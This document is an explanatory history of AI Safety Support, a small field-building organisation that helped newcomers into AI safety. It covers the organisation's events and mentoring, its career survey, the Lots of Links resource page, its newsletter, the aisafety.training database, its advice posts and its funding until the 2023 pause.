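# AI Safety Support's resource lists, newsletter and community services

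## How AI Safety Support began and what newcomers said they needed, 2020–2021

JJ Hepburn and Linda Linsefors founded AI Safety Support (AISS), a small organisation, in 2020 to help people enter AI safety research. It ran online events, matched newcomers with mentors, gave free career advice over calls, published a newsletter and maintained a long page of links. It operated until July 2023, and some of its services continued after that.

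AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. AISS and the people around it were most concerned about a global catastrophe or human extinction, which they called existential risk, or x-risk. Some AI safety work is technical, such as finding ways for an AI system to learn what people actually want from it. Some concerns governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that shape how companies and states build AI. AISS did field-building, which means helping a research field grow through training, events, advice and similar work, rather than doing the research itself.

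The field was hard to get into in 2020. Linsefors, answering newcomers' questions in May 2021, wrote that there were still not many AI safety professors, although more and more universities had a few doctoral students or postdocs interested in the subject. Internships existed but were usually very competitive, and many required applicants to write their own research proposal, which is hard for someone who has never spoken to a researcher in the field. There was no journal, and much of the research appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with more on personal pages. Study guides, research agendas and several reading lists were scattered across the web, and newcomers could use them only if they already knew where to look.

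### The founders and their aims

Linsefors's Effective Altruism Forum profile, *Linda Linsefors*, reads "Physicist, Effective Altruist and AI safety student/researcher/organiser". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members worry about AI. Both founders had already organised events such as AI Safety Camp, where small teams plan a research project online and then work on it at a short retreat.

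AISS grew out of an event that the pandemic forced online. Linsefors had planned an "unconference" on technical AI safety, a meeting where participants fill the schedule with their own sessions, at a residential hub for charitable projects in Blackpool, England. It was held online as Web-TAISU on 13–17 May 2020, and the AISS web page dates from the same month. The initiative became an incorporated association in Australia in October 2020. Linsefors announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 November 2020, the date given in the forum's entry on the group, *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. By then, one founder had spent most of their working time on AISS since April and the other since June, and they were relying on donations to continue.

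AI Safety Support said it aimed to fill gaps in the career pipeline by giving operational support to early-career researchers and people moving into the field from other work. It also described its aim more broadly as empowering people who want to do AI safety research. Newcomers could book a call with either founder. The founders admitted they didn't have all the answers, but thought they could probably give callers a better overview of the career options than they already had.

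This modest aim assumed that plenty of people already wanted to do the research and were trying to, but that many were held back because they had no colleagues nearby, no one to ask or no idea which programme to apply for. Solving these problems would help much less if the main obstacle was a shortage of paid posts. The survey that AISS ran a few months later gives some evidence on this, though it is not clear-cut.

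### The services AISS announced

The oldest service was the AI Safety Discussion Day, an online meeting about ongoing research. In *AI Safety Discussion Days*, Linsefors (2020) scheduled the first for Sunday 7 June, to keep the conversation going after Web-TAISU. It was to run from midnight to midnight UTC so that people in every time zone could take part, and anyone would be able to add a talk, discussion or workshop to the schedule.

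Linsefors also wrote down in advance how the project might fail. The schedule might not fill up, which would do no harm, or there might not be enough to talk about every month. Linsefors set no minimum standard for taking part, believing that junior researchers learn a lot by listening to senior ones. The serious worry was that this could ruin the event if every conversation sank to the level of its least informed participant. The plan was to watch for this and encourage good moderation, and if that did not work, to label sessions as beginner-friendly or not. Linsefors asked people who stayed away to explain why, because low attendance alone would not show which problem had caused it.

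By 12 October 2020 the event had shrunk from 24 hours to three and a half, as the schedule in *Online AI Safety Discussion Day* shows. The first 90 minutes were for a welcome, a talk and a short break. For the next hour, software paired participants at random for short one-on-one conversations. In the last hour anyone could suggest a topic, people marked the topics that interested them, and an algorithm sorted the participants into groups. Later the organisers dropped the separate pairing platform and held everything in one Zoom call, with discussion groups of three to five. The host, Linsefors or Hepburn, chose what came next based on the time left and the mood.

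When AISS made its announcement in November, the Discussion Days ran twice a month. On the second Monday they ran from 18:00 to 21:30 UTC, which suited Europe, Africa and the Americas. On the fourth Monday, except in December, they ran from 08:00 to 11:30 UTC, for Asia, the Pacific, Europe and Africa.

The AISS page *Discussion Days* lists eight of these events with speakers between August 2020 and January 2021, and the programme was fairly advanced for beginners. Vanessa Kosoy presented a draft proposal for getting an AI system to learn people's preferences by asking them questions. David Krueger spoke about causality in reinforcement learning, a method of training systems by reward. A team from AI Safety Camp presented early results and asked for feedback. AISS told speakers to make the talk useful to themselves and not to worry too much about whether everyone could follow, since someone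 in such a mixed audience would be lost or bored whatever they did. That seems reasonable for a research seminar, but it meant that the Discussion Days mostly served people who had already started or were about to, while everyone else could listen in. The last one on the page took place on 11 January 2021, and in May Linsefors wrote that AISS would organise events again once it had sorted out funding and staffing.

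Many groups had moved online in 2020, each with its own schedule. The AISafety.com Reading Group, for instance, usually met on Thursdays at 18:45 UTC. AISS collected every online event it knew of, in AI safety and related subjects, in one shared calendar and asked readers to report any that were missing. The announcement also included a list of more permanent resources, which grew into the Lots of Links page.

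Hepburn and Linsefors had spoken to people who wanted a mentor and others who were willing to be one, and they proposed to match them as an experiment. As a rule of thumb, a mentor should be at least a third-year PhD student, or an independent researcher with a few publications. That is a low bar by the standards of most sciences, but the founders argued that in such a new field, someone with that experience was already more senior than most. They set no minimum for mentees, but warned that more experienced people would be harder to match with someone who knew more. They asked mentees to be specific about what they wanted, such as help with a particular research project, and people could sign up for both roles. The first round closed on 30 November 2020, with pairing in December and mentoring to begin in January at the earliest. By May 2021 Linsefors thought a second round was likely but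 could not say when. AISS later gave organisational support to a separate mentoring programme, which began a pilot in June 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a fund that supports work on long-term and existential risks.

Andrei Alexandru, not AISS, set up the AI Alignment Slack, a chat workspace with separate channels for different subjects. AISS helped it grow and used it as a meeting place between events. Two channels served the Discussion Days, one for general follow-up and one for questions to the last speaker. Others were for personal introductions, finding a study partner, and particular branches of research. Another was for swapping tips on applying to graduate school and talking to other applicants. Because each university had so few specialists, the founders thought that students interested in AI safety would do better if several of them joined the same programme,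 and that this was more likely if they talked to each other before applying. By May 2021, another channel introduced its members to a new person every month.

### The Career Bottlenecks Survey

Hepburn and Linsefors had planned a survey of career obstacles in 2020 but put it on hold until they were sure of a year's funding. They ran it in early 2021. One question was "Anything you would like help with? What would make you more efficient?", and they invited respondents to write a wish list.

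Linsefors replied to the answers, first in an email to respondents who had left an address and then publicly on 28 May 2021. Many of the replies pointed to something that already existed. One respondent wanted a searchable, frequently updated database of AI safety papers, and Linsefors linked to one. Another wanted to know where employers advertised jobs, and Linsefors suggested the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. A third wanted an online course with hard problem sets and quizzes. A project to build one had run out of money, but as far as Linsefors knew, the finished lessons still worked.

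Linsefors had no such answer for other wishes. One respondent just wanted decent pay, job security and visible results. Linsefors replied that junior researchers generally did not get job security, and that nobody could promise results, since any line of research might turn out to be a dead end. Another respondent, an economist or someone interested in economics, could see no way to contribute. Linsefors agreed that economics probably had a lot to offer and that no established line of research yet drew on it, so the person would have to find their own questions.

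Linsefors included only the wishes to which there was something useful to say, so these replies don't show what share of all the wishes could already be answered. Judging that would also require a list of the unanswered wishes, and a reader asked in a comment whether one would follow.

The closest thing to a count came later, when Ash Jafari asked AISS for the survey data and reported on it in *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. Jafari grouped respondents by whether they described their current situation as industry or academia. 89 people in industry and 31 in academia answered the question about what would help them, and 38 and 27 answered the one about what information they were missing. The academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews of the field and ideas for projects or problems. People in industry asked much more about jobs, internships,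 fellowships and ways to show employers their ability. Academics were also less concerned with funding, which surprised Jafari. This may be because many of them were doctoral students on stipends, while engineers in industry would have to give up a salary to move into AI safety.

These differences make sense, and they suggest that one list would have to serve at least two kinds of reader. But the groups are small, with 31 academics and 89 people in industry. Even if AISS had drawn its respondents at random, a gap between the groups would need to be about 20 percentage points to rule out chance with the usual confidence, or nearer 25 points for the question about missing information. These thresholds assume shares near one half, where the uncertainty is greatest. Jafari called the results directional, and noted that the line between industry and academia can be blurry and that new programmes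 had started since early 2021.

In a comment under Jafari's analysis, Linsefors recalled that a substantial fraction of survey respondents had wanted some kind of help or resource that already existed but that they did not know about. Linsefors, who had read the answers most closely, could no longer remember the percentage and thought it was "something in the range 20%-70%". The comment is identifiable as Linsefors's because Jafari's reply opens "Hi Linda" and the commenter refers to the published survey replies as their own. The comment also explained that AISS had never analysed the data itself because Linsefors left the organisation a few months after the survey.

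If this estimate is anywhere near right, it is the main argument for lists and newsletters. A new research post costs a salary every year and helps one person, whereas a link costs almost nothing to add and thousands of people can use it. When people lack only the knowledge that help exists, a good page of links solves the whole problem, far more cheaply than anything else AISS could have done. But the range is very wide. At 70%, a directory would come ahead of almost everything else, while at 20% it would still be worth having, but most of the effort should probably go elsewhere.

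People also could not always use the resources that existed, as Linsefors's replies often show. Internships had far more applicants than places, and grants for people who wanted to give up their day jobs depended on a fund's approval. Someone who learns of an internship from a list but does not get it is no closer to a career, even though the list nominally met one of their wishes.

Linsefors said that most respondents were new to AISS because it had spread the survey as widely as it could. This corrected Jafari's first impression that AISS had surveyed people it already worked with. Judging by when the responses arrived, Linsefors estimated that about half came from the audience of Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety. Viewers of an introductory channel may well know less about what is available than, say, doctoral students in the field, which would raise the share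 of respondents who lacked information. But everyone who answered had already found at least one AI safety channel or mailing list, and people who had found none were presumably even less aware, so leaving them out would lower it. There is no way to tell which bias is larger, so the survey cannot give the share of all would-be entrants who lacked information. It also did not follow up with anyone to see whether being told about a resource made a difference.

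A later set of interviews, *Problems of people new to AI safety*, gives a rather different picture. Most interviewees mentioned no trouble keeping up with important information, though some complained that it was poorly structured and scattered over forums, Twitter and personal blogs. Almost half said they had nobody around them who shared their interest, including nearly everyone who lived outside the United States and the United Kingdom. These answers support the case for the Slack and the Discussion Days. They are weaker evidence against the links, because people do not complain about missing something they have never heard of. An interviewee who feels well informed may be the kind of person Linsefors had in mind, and only someone who knows the field and reads the wishes one by one, as Linsefors did, could tell.

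## The Lots of Links page

Lots of Links is the part of AI Safety Support's work aimed most directly at people who do not know what already exists. It dates back to the November 2020 announcement, in which Linsefors distinguished news from "more static resources" such as study guides and research agendas. For news, readers could already sign up to the Alignment Newsletter and a group run by 80,000 Hours. Linsefors had tried to list all of the static resources in one place, though the list was still growing. AI Safety Support asked readers to report anything it had forgotten or put in the wrong category.

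### Authorship and history

The page has outlasted the organisation, and Linsefors is still its named maintainer. A note at the top describes the page as "sporadically maintained" and gives an email address for anyone willing to help. The last update was on 13 December 2024.

The page contains text from more than one period. One section still lists AISS with the remark "that's us!", more than a year after AISS stopped operating. Elsewhere Linsefors is clearly writing alone, explaining that the Twitter section is very incomplete because "I (Linda) don't use twitter". The page's current opinions are therefore best read as Linsefors's, and Hepburn may never have shared some of them.

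Several guides for newcomers have directed people to the page. *AI safety starter pack*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended AISS's list of resources along with its newsletter and career coaching. A commenter on Akash's *Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about* (2022) suggested six other collections of links, starting with AISS's, which they said "stays pretty up to date". *List of links for getting into AI safety* also includes Lots of Links, among other guides and reading lists. This is perhaps more telling, because the compiler was looking for a way into the field at the time and had made the list for personal use, so at least one of the page's intended readers thought it worth keeping.

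### What the page contains

Most entries are a bare link, sometimes with a few words of comment. The main categories are these:

- **Communities and news.** There is a discussion group for people with some background in AI, which sends beginners to a separate open group. The AI Alignment Slack is here too, as are regional groups such as the Equiano Institute, a grassroots lab for Africa and the Global South. Among the newsletters is *AI Safety in China*, from the organisation Concordia AI.
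- **Programs.** AI Safety Camp appears as a part-time online research program, and ML4Good as a series of intensive in-person bootcamps. For dates, Linsefors links to the calendar on AISafety.com, a separate site with its own directories.
- **Self-study courses and reading lists.** These include AI Safety Fundamentals, the curriculum of the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), and a study guide by the researcher John Wentworth.
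- **Research and career advice.** Rohin Shah's list of frequently asked questions for alignment researchers is here, and so is a field guide to research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with a note on which part is best.
- **PhD advice.** Linsefors's own *Should you do a PhD?* stands beside Andrej Karpathy's survival guide and instructions for emailing a potential supervisor. Another link goes to a list of mostly academic AI safety professionals, for readers who need someone to email.
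- **Research agendas.** The technical ones include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and the agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, who had spoken at a Discussion Day. A shorter governance section includes Allan Dafoe's agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- **Books and videos.** Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* are on the book list, and Robert Miles's channel is among the videos.
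- **Organisations.** Linsefors sorts these by whether they do technical work, governance, or forecasting and strategy. Examples are Redwood Research in Berkeley and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington.

A newer section covers software for research, such as Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's framework for testing language models. Linsefors warns that this section is "extra incomplete".

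The funding list includes a grant for career development and transitions and an undergraduate scholarship, both from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes grants to existing charities. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a fund focused on s-risks, which are risks of vast suffering. The Foresight Institute funds a few approaches to AI safety, including those drawing on neuroscience, security and cryptography. Fundraising platforms have their own heading. The housing section lists CEEALAR, the hub in Blackpool that offers free food and rooms to people working on effective altruist projects. Linsefors had planned to hold the 2020 unconference there. CEEALAR was still taking guests in 2026, when AISafety.com chose it for the four-day *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026* in September.

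The short comments save a beginner some trouble. Linsefors points out, for example, that MIRI's "research guide" is really a study guide. OpenAI's course on deep reinforcement learning teaches AI rather than AI safety, though Linsefors still thinks it useful. A beginner who found the course through a search engine could easily spend a week on it before noticing that it doesn't cover safety.

### Using it: an engineer who wants a course and a grant

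The page is a reference for looking up "something specific", and Linsefors does not expect anyone to read it from top to bottom. Linsefors advises newcomers who feel overwhelmed to contact AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group that offers guidance calls, or to look only at the highlighted links.

The page is meant for specific questions, such as where a software engineer with no background in AI research could find an evening course and a grant to live on while changing careers. The page works well for courses. AI Safety Fundamentals is the obvious first choice. That name is out of date, because BlueDot Impact now runs its courses under its own name, but the courses are still running. AISafety.com's home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, presents BlueDot's courses as the standard introduction, with a technical and a governance track. The Effective Altruism Forum's index of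 posts on the subject, *AI safety resources and materials*, includes a February 2026 post on running versions of BlueDot's courses and an August 2026 invitation to a reading group on one of them.

ARENA would make a sensible second step for an engineer, who wouldn't need a place on the program because Linsefors explains how to find the full curriculum. In *Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post* (2026), former Google employee Jen Baik described an appeal to laid-off technology workers, and a commenter recommended sending such people to ARENA and BlueDot, among others. Linsefors marked another entry, the ML for Alignment Bootcamp, as not running, but noted that readers could still ask for its curriculum.

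The grant is harder to find. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports organisations, the scholarship is for undergraduates, and the other two funds suit the engineer only if their interests match. That leaves Open Philanthropy's funding for career development and transitions, which is the right kind of grant. But Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and, more importantly for someone about to resign from a job, the entry does not show whether the program is accepting applications.

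Newer resources are better on this point. AISafety.com's database of funders shows who is currently open to applications. In January 2026 the site also launched a newsletter listing new funding opportunities and those about to close, which it expected to send about twice a month. According to the launch post, *New AI safety funding newsletter*, several people running AI safety projects had complained that application windows were a pain to track. Training programs have the same problem: Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, warned that many of the coming winter's cohorts had closed by October, and advised people to fill in expression-of-interest forms when nothing was open. The engineer would therefore find a good course and the name of a funder on Lots of Links, but would have to look elsewhere to find out whether to apply now.

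### The warning about jobs at AI labs

The page offers opinions as well as links. Beside the link to 80,000 Hours' job board, Linsefors warns that the board includes jobs at "AI capabilities labs", companies such as OpenAI that work on making AI more powerful. Linsefors writes, "Please don't apply for these jobs," and adds that readers should not assume even the labs' safety roles are good jobs for someone who cares about AI safety.

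The reasoning is in a note on organisations that do both safety and capabilities work. Linsefors accepts that their staff do valuable safety research. But the organisations also employ people to advance capabilities, which speeds up AI development and leaves less time to solve the safety problem. On this view, an employee who helps such a company succeed may do harm on balance, however good their own project is.

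The usual argument for taking a safety job at an AI company is that the company will build its systems whether or not a particular applicant joins. If the applicant refuses, the job may go to someone who cares less about safety, and people inside a lab can study its strongest models before anyone else. The strength of this argument depends on how easily the company could replace the applicant and whether its safety staff can change what it does. A newcomer can rarely judge either from a job advertisement.

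The warning seems better supported for capabilities jobs than for safety jobs. Linsefors argues only that safety jobs "should not be assumed" to be good, which is a reason to ask hard questions before accepting one, but not a reason never to apply. Linsefors also objects only to employment, and still recommends OpenAI's course.

Others who point newcomers to jobs have made different choices. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still linked to the job board in September 2026, and AISafety.com takes its job listings from a filtered part of the same database. Larkin lists a paid residency at Anthropic, another company that builds frontier models, among the ways into the field. Linsefors kept the link to the job board and put the objection next to it, so readers who disagree with the objection can still use the board.

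### Criticisms of the page

In May 2023 Lizka, a forum user who has also run a newsletter on effective altruism, published a list of AI safety newsletters and other resources. Lizka called Lots of Links great and the closest thing to the new list, but thought it a pity that readers could not comment on it to add entries or share their opinions of them. Lizka's own list was a forum post, and readers used the comments to suggest more newsletters and a section for similar collections. Linsefors invites suggestions by email, which works well enough for additions but does not show readers each other's opinions, such as that a course was too hard.

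Open comments don't keep a list current, though, because someone still has to edit it. Akash's list had an active comment thread, but updates stopped in February 2023, with a note that the list might be out of date. One commenter proposed moving the material into Stampy, a collaborative question-and-answer project, where it could be continually updated, and Akash agreed.

A more serious problem is that Lots of Links has not been updated for almost two years, and some of it was already out of date in December 2024. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 but still appears under three headings in the list of organisations. The ten technical research agendas that carry dates are all from between 2016 and 2020, though the section also includes newer work on large language models. Linsefors had evidently kept adding entries, but nobody seems to have checked the old ones thoroughly.

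AISafety.com had the same problem. Robertson, who works on the site, wrote that lists of courses, funders and local groups generally go out of date, and that the team had mostly made changes as it heard of them. It then added scheduled checks so that it would not miss any. This work takes labour, and the site's *About us* page says it has 1.25 salaried employees, many volunteers and about $100,000 a year. One volunteer with an email address cannot do as much, so it is sensible for Linsefors to link to AISafety.com's calendar and course list.

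Some entries go out of date faster than others. Linsefors links to the initial reading list of a program called Refine. Akash noted that Refine had ended, but that doesn't make the readings less useful. Books and essays on how to do research also stay useful for a fairly long time. Programs, grants and jobs go out of date much sooner, and they were never really the "static resources" that Linsefors set out to collect in 2020.

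Even an up-to-date list might not help someone choose. On 7 September 2026 a forum user named Rasool asked, "Where do you point newcomers who want to get involved in AI safety?", nearly six years after Linsefors had first offered a list as the answer. In forum comments from 2026, someone involved in AI Safety Quest's own recommendations explained that general advice is too vague to use, while specific advice makes the page very long. Filtering the advice by each reader's seniority, previous career, location, family and other circumstances soon becomes unmanageable. Most of the resources are also things to read, which favours people who like learning that way. AI Safety Quest settled on a short list of stable introductory resources and left readers to go deeper by themselves.

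Another commenter was more critical of links in general, and thought that coaching programs exist largely to pick out what is relevant to a particular person. But someone who had done such coaching said they often sent most people the same links. Telling people face to face that a resource was great seemed to help a little, and explaining why it suited someone in their position seemed to help more. If that is typical, a short page of well-chosen links could replace a fair part of a coach's work, and the main benefit of a coaching call would be to give people a reason to start.

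Newcomers often value the conversations highly. Madeleine L (2026), in *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, describes gaining at least something from every one-to-one meeting at a conference in Oxford and leaving convinced of their value. This is one person's account, and people at such a conference have already found the community. Demand can also outrun the supply of advisers. Baik's appeal brought 27 calls in 24 hours, a rate no individual could sustain for long, and a course provider later counted five applications that credited the post.

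A compiler can make a list more selective without a call. Linsefors links to a spreadsheet of technical courses and reading lists compiled by Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects. Nonlinear's *If you want to learn technical AI safety, here's a list* also recommends one curriculum for beginners, Richard Ngo's for AGI Safety Fundamentals, because it was shorter, better structured and broader than most alternatives. Linsefors's highlighted links serve a similar purpose, though highlighting a course does not show why it is better than another.

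The best evidence that presentation matters comes from AISafety.com's redesign. Bryce Robertson announced it in *New homepage for AI safety resources* (November 2025), admitting that the old site "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". The team had learned that many regular users knew of only one or two of its ten resource pages, and often found the others useful once someone showed them. Robertson did not report how many people the team had asked, but if regular users could miss most of the site, a first-time visitor could easily miss most of a long page like Lots of Links.

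The new home page directs people to the sections most relevant to them, and Robertson was considering a chatbot that would take account of a visitor's goals, skills and location. A commenter from AI Safety Quest welcomed the change. The group's volunteers already shared AISafety.com with callers more than any other resource, and about a third of their calls could have been a guided tour of the site.

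## The newsletter and the database of training programs, 2021–2023

Lots of Links works best for material that rarely changes. People who want to join a program also need current information, especially application deadlines, and in November 2020 AISS offered little of that beyond its shared calendar of online events. By January 2023 it was sending a monthly newsletter and had opened aisafety.training, a database of training programs, to the public.

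By July 2022, according to the forum entry *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, AISS had received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $200,000 from the Future Fund (a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX), and $25,000 from EA Funds. AISS hired for at least one position in 2021, and in December of that year it was offering free health coaching to anyone working on AI safety.

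### The newsletter

The newsletter probably began between late 2020 and early 2022. When AI Safety Support announced itself in November 2020, Linsefors recommended other people's newsletters but didn't mention one from AI Safety Support. Marius Hobbhahn listed an AISS newsletter in *AI safety starter pack*, a guide for newcomers published on 28 March 2022. Hobbhahn planned to update the guide regularly, so the mention could be a later addition.

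The only description of the newsletter's contents comes from January 2023, when Hepburn offered it to people who wanted "a monthly reminder of upcoming events". No past issues or subscriber figures are public, so it isn't known who wrote it, how many people read it or what else it contained.

It's also unclear when the last issue went out. In a footnote to *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources* (2023), Lizka listed the newsletter as no longer active. The list first appeared in May 2023, two months before AISS stopped operating, but Lizka edited it later and may have added the footnote then.

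### How aisafety.training worked

AISS had kept the database as an internal document "for some time" and used it in its free career coaching calls, where advisers needed to know what callers could apply to. Hepburn made a version public on 17 January 2023 and explained it in AISS's *Announcing aisafety.training*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post.

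The database covered programs, conferences and other events, and visitors could view it in three ways. One view showed application deadlines. Another was a timeline of when each program ran, which would help someone see whether a summer fellowship overlapped with a course. The third was a plain table. Hepburn included pictures of all three in the announcement and warned that the pictures would soon be out of date.

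Readers could add missing programs to the database through a form and send corrections by email. In a comment under the announcement, AI Safety Support also offered automatic emails about new and updated events, which readers could choose to receive daily or weekly.

These alerts were separate from the monthly newsletter and much more useful for deadlines. If a program advertises ten days before it closes, a newsletter sent every thirty days has about a one in three chance of reaching readers in time. A weekly email would always reach them in time, though it might leave only three days to write the application. The newsletter was better suited to people who wanted to follow the field without getting a message every few days.

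Hepburn wanted people to depend less on word of mouth. At the time, someone might hear of a program because a friend had done it or because the organiser had posted in a group they belonged to. That worked badly for people who had nobody around them with the same interest. They would still have to hear about aisafety.training from someone, but not about each program separately.

The timeline was also meant to help organisers plan around other events. This seems sensible, since many events in such a small field presumably compete for the same participants and speakers. It is unknown whether any organiser moved a date because of the timeline.

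Hepburn asked for volunteers who could consistently give a few hours a week to updating the database, which meant checking the places where organisers might post announcements and handling the form and corrections. Volunteers could leave a comment or join the chat server of Alignment Ecosystem Development, a volunteer group whose members worked on the database there. The group was also working on aisafety.community, a directory of online and offline communities, and preparing a map of the field at aisafety.world. AISS had started and announced the database, but other people shared the work from the public launch onwards, if not before.

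The projects shared the aim of bringing AI safety resources together in one place. One LessWrong commenter was waiting for a single website that could replace all their AI safety bookmarks. Another replied that they were working on it and pointed to the unfinished aisafety.world.

The database had a much narrower job than Lots of Links. An entry with a deadline goes out of date on a known day, so a maintainer can find it without reading the whole page, whereas a link to a closed institute looks like any other link. However, on a later version of aisafety.training, the maintainers warned that dates entered before the organisers announced them might be wrong, and told visitors to check each program's own website. An expected date is still useful to someone planning a summer, as long as they confirm it before booking travel.

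The later version also had a section for people studying by themselves. The maintainers explained that facilitated courses were usually heavily oversubscribed, but that the materials were open to everyone and plenty of other people wanted to learn. Visitors could choose a course and look for partners in the study-buddies channel of the AI Alignment Slack. This was an alternative for anyone who had missed out on a place, though a study group offers no stipend and usually no mentor. The maintainers also listed some machine learning courses and warned visitors not to drift into a job that only makes AI more capable.

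### The advice that went with the lists

The database listed training programs, but AISS left advice about which ones newcomers should try, and whether they should apply yet, to its coaching calls. There is no public record of what its advisers told callers, but it was probably similar to the advice Hepburn wrote for the forums.

In July 2021 Hepburn addressed people who had time and motivation but no mentor, lab or computing power. Hepburn thought many of them were spending too long on prerequisites. Someone could study programming or mathematics for six months and produce nothing that interested anyone else. If they spent the same six months on an alignment project and it failed, the field would be no worse off, and they would have learned how to plan and manage research.

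To find a project, Hepburn also advised newcomers to read papers and posts "with the intention of getting distracted", following whatever interests them instead of working through a reading list. They shouldn't take notes or write summaries, since nobody will examine them and the papers will still be there. Instead, they should write down questions about what is missing, what is unclear and what they disagree with, then look for answers in the references. If the references don't answer a question, they have found a gap, and even a post that clarifies a small part of someone else's paper would be useful. Some questions will never get beyond one line, while others will grow to a page with ideas for experiments. Newcomers should choose the question they can't stop thinking about as their project.

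The most useful objection came from a commenter who agreed that many people feel too held back, but thought that many others don't feel held back enough. They might attempt a deep reinforcement learning project when they would do better to take OpenAI's introductory course first. Another reader suggested that such a person would soon realize the project was too hard and could take the course then. The first reader doubted this, because beginners may believe that machine learning always means adjusting settings until something works. The software may be capping their reward values without telling them, so that their adjustments do nothing. They may also not know that there are tools for plotting how training is going. A course that presents things in the right order avoids both problems.

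Hepburn accepted that this was tricky and compared advice to medicine, some of which is safe for almost everyone and some of which should come only from a professional who knows the patient. Hepburn thought borderline cases should start with the harder project, because they could fall back on the course.

The objection seems right to me as far as machine learning experiments go, because falling back depends on noticing that something is wrong.

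An experienced adviser can often spot in half an hour what a beginner would miss for weeks, which is a good argument for offering calls as well as lists. Hepburn's post ended with a link to a list of study guides, research agendas and other resources, and another for booking a conversation.

Hepburn wrote about applications six months later, in *The Application is not the Applicant* (January 2022). When AISS was hiring in 2021, it offered feedback to everyone who had not reached the interview stage. Hepburn found that some of them would easily have been among the top few candidates if their applications had represented them better. It's hard to tell how common this was, because Hepburn gave no numbers and the finding covers only people who accepted the offer.

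The post explains why good applicants get rejected. Accepting a bad candidate gives an organisation a problem for months, whereas it usually never finds out that it rejected a good one. Reviewers therefore worry more about whom they accept than whom they turn away. They are also short of time, because applications nearly always grow faster than the capacity to review them, so they look for reasons to reject in the early stages. Hepburn advised applicants to assume that the reviewer is "incredibly lazy", will not look anything up and may never interview them to hear an explanation. Hepburn had often rejected people simply because an answer didn't contain anything to judge.

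A rejection is therefore weak evidence about the person. Hepburn suggested rereading the application to see what the reviewer had actually rejected, and reading guides written for reviewers, which cover what guides for applicants leave out. The same applies to grants. When someone complains that a fund turned down their project, the project they describe may not be the one in their application.

This also makes a list of deadlines more valuable. Suppose a good applicant has a 20% chance at each program. If the decisions were independent, applying to five programs would give them about a 67% chance of at least one acceptance. The decisions are not independent, because an applicant who sends the same vague answers to five reviewers will probably get five rejections. The database could help people apply to more programs, and a coaching call or Hepburn's post could help them write better applications.

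But neither creates more places. If a program has thirty places and hundreds of applicants, a caller who gets in by writing a better application takes a place from someone else. The field gains if reviewers can pick out the stronger researchers more reliably, but it does not gain an extra researcher for every caller who gets in. One commenter noted that Hepburn took the review process as given, and thought this was fair for a post meant to be of immediate help.

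### How other guides sent people to AISS

Hobbhahn's *AI safety starter pack* was probably the most prominent recommendation. Hobbhahn had found in conversations that people trying to enter the field often did not know what materials existed, much as Linsefors had found in the survey. The guide was for people interested in technical work, and Hobbhahn claimed that two or three hours a week on the recommended material would give them a good understanding of the field within a year.

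Besides the newsletter, coaching and list of resources, Hobbhahn pointed readers to AISS's health coach and feedback events, and to both of Hepburn's posts. AISS was one of about fifteen entries in the guide. For readers who would do only one thing, Hobbhahn instead recommended the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Hobbhahn also thanked Hepburn, AISS's founder, among others for feedback on the guide, so Hobbhahn already knew Hepburn when recommending AISS.

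Hobbhahn's own biggest obstacles had been psychological rather than a lack of resources or funding, which complicates the case for lists. Hobbhahn had felt not capable enough for such an important problem, and had kept putting off starting until there was time to do it properly. More links would not have helped much and might have made this worse. A conversation with a sympathetic adviser could have helped, which may be why Hobbhahn urged readers who felt stuck to ask others for help.

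Other organisations recommended the database for more specific purposes. In its spring 2023 newsletter, Apart, which runs research hackathons, sent readers to aisafety.training for conferences and to a different site for jobs. In its *Resources*, the Canadian group AIGS described the database as suited to people "further along on their path" into the field. That description is fair, since many programs expect applicants to know the basics, and a complete beginner would probably get more from a course or a call.

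People who advised newcomers knew about these services and thought them worth recommending, but their recommendations don't show how many readers followed the links. Two people commented under Hobbhahn's guide that they had signed up to a newsletter, but neither named it, and they may have meant Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, which Hobbhahn also recommended.

In one clearer case, a LessWrong comment containing only the words *AI Safety Support* and a link to the coaching page received the reply, "Thank you! I have scheduled a call." The person did not report how the call went.

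## The 2023 pause and the services that continued

AISS depended on grants from a few funders, and by the summer of 2023 it had run out of money. On 30 July Hepburn announced that it was on indefinite pause. Newcomers can still find most of what it offered, though mostly from other people. The charity behind AISS continued to handle millions of dollars for other projects.

### Grants and spending, 2021–2022

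The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended its $200,000 for AISS in the first half of 2021. In July the LTFF added $25,000, which paid Hepburn's salary for six months. Evan Hubinger, one of the LTFF's managers, gave the reasons in *July 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021). AISS's future was unclear, and the fund wanted to support Hepburn whatever happened to the organisation. Hubinger thought Hepburn was doing good work in one-to-one calls and would be disappointed to see Hepburn take a day job, the likely alternative. But Hubinger had no strong view about what Hepburn should do, and thought other operations work might also suit Hepburn.

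AISS spent $170,000 in 2021 and planned to spend about $650,000 in 2022. In December 2021 it had about $440,000 in cash and pledges, enough for eight months at the planned rate. The $200,000 that the Future Fund announced in 2022 would have extended that to about a year. AISS was still operating in January 2023, when Hepburn opened aisafety.training to the public, so it must have spent more slowly than planned or found money elsewhere.

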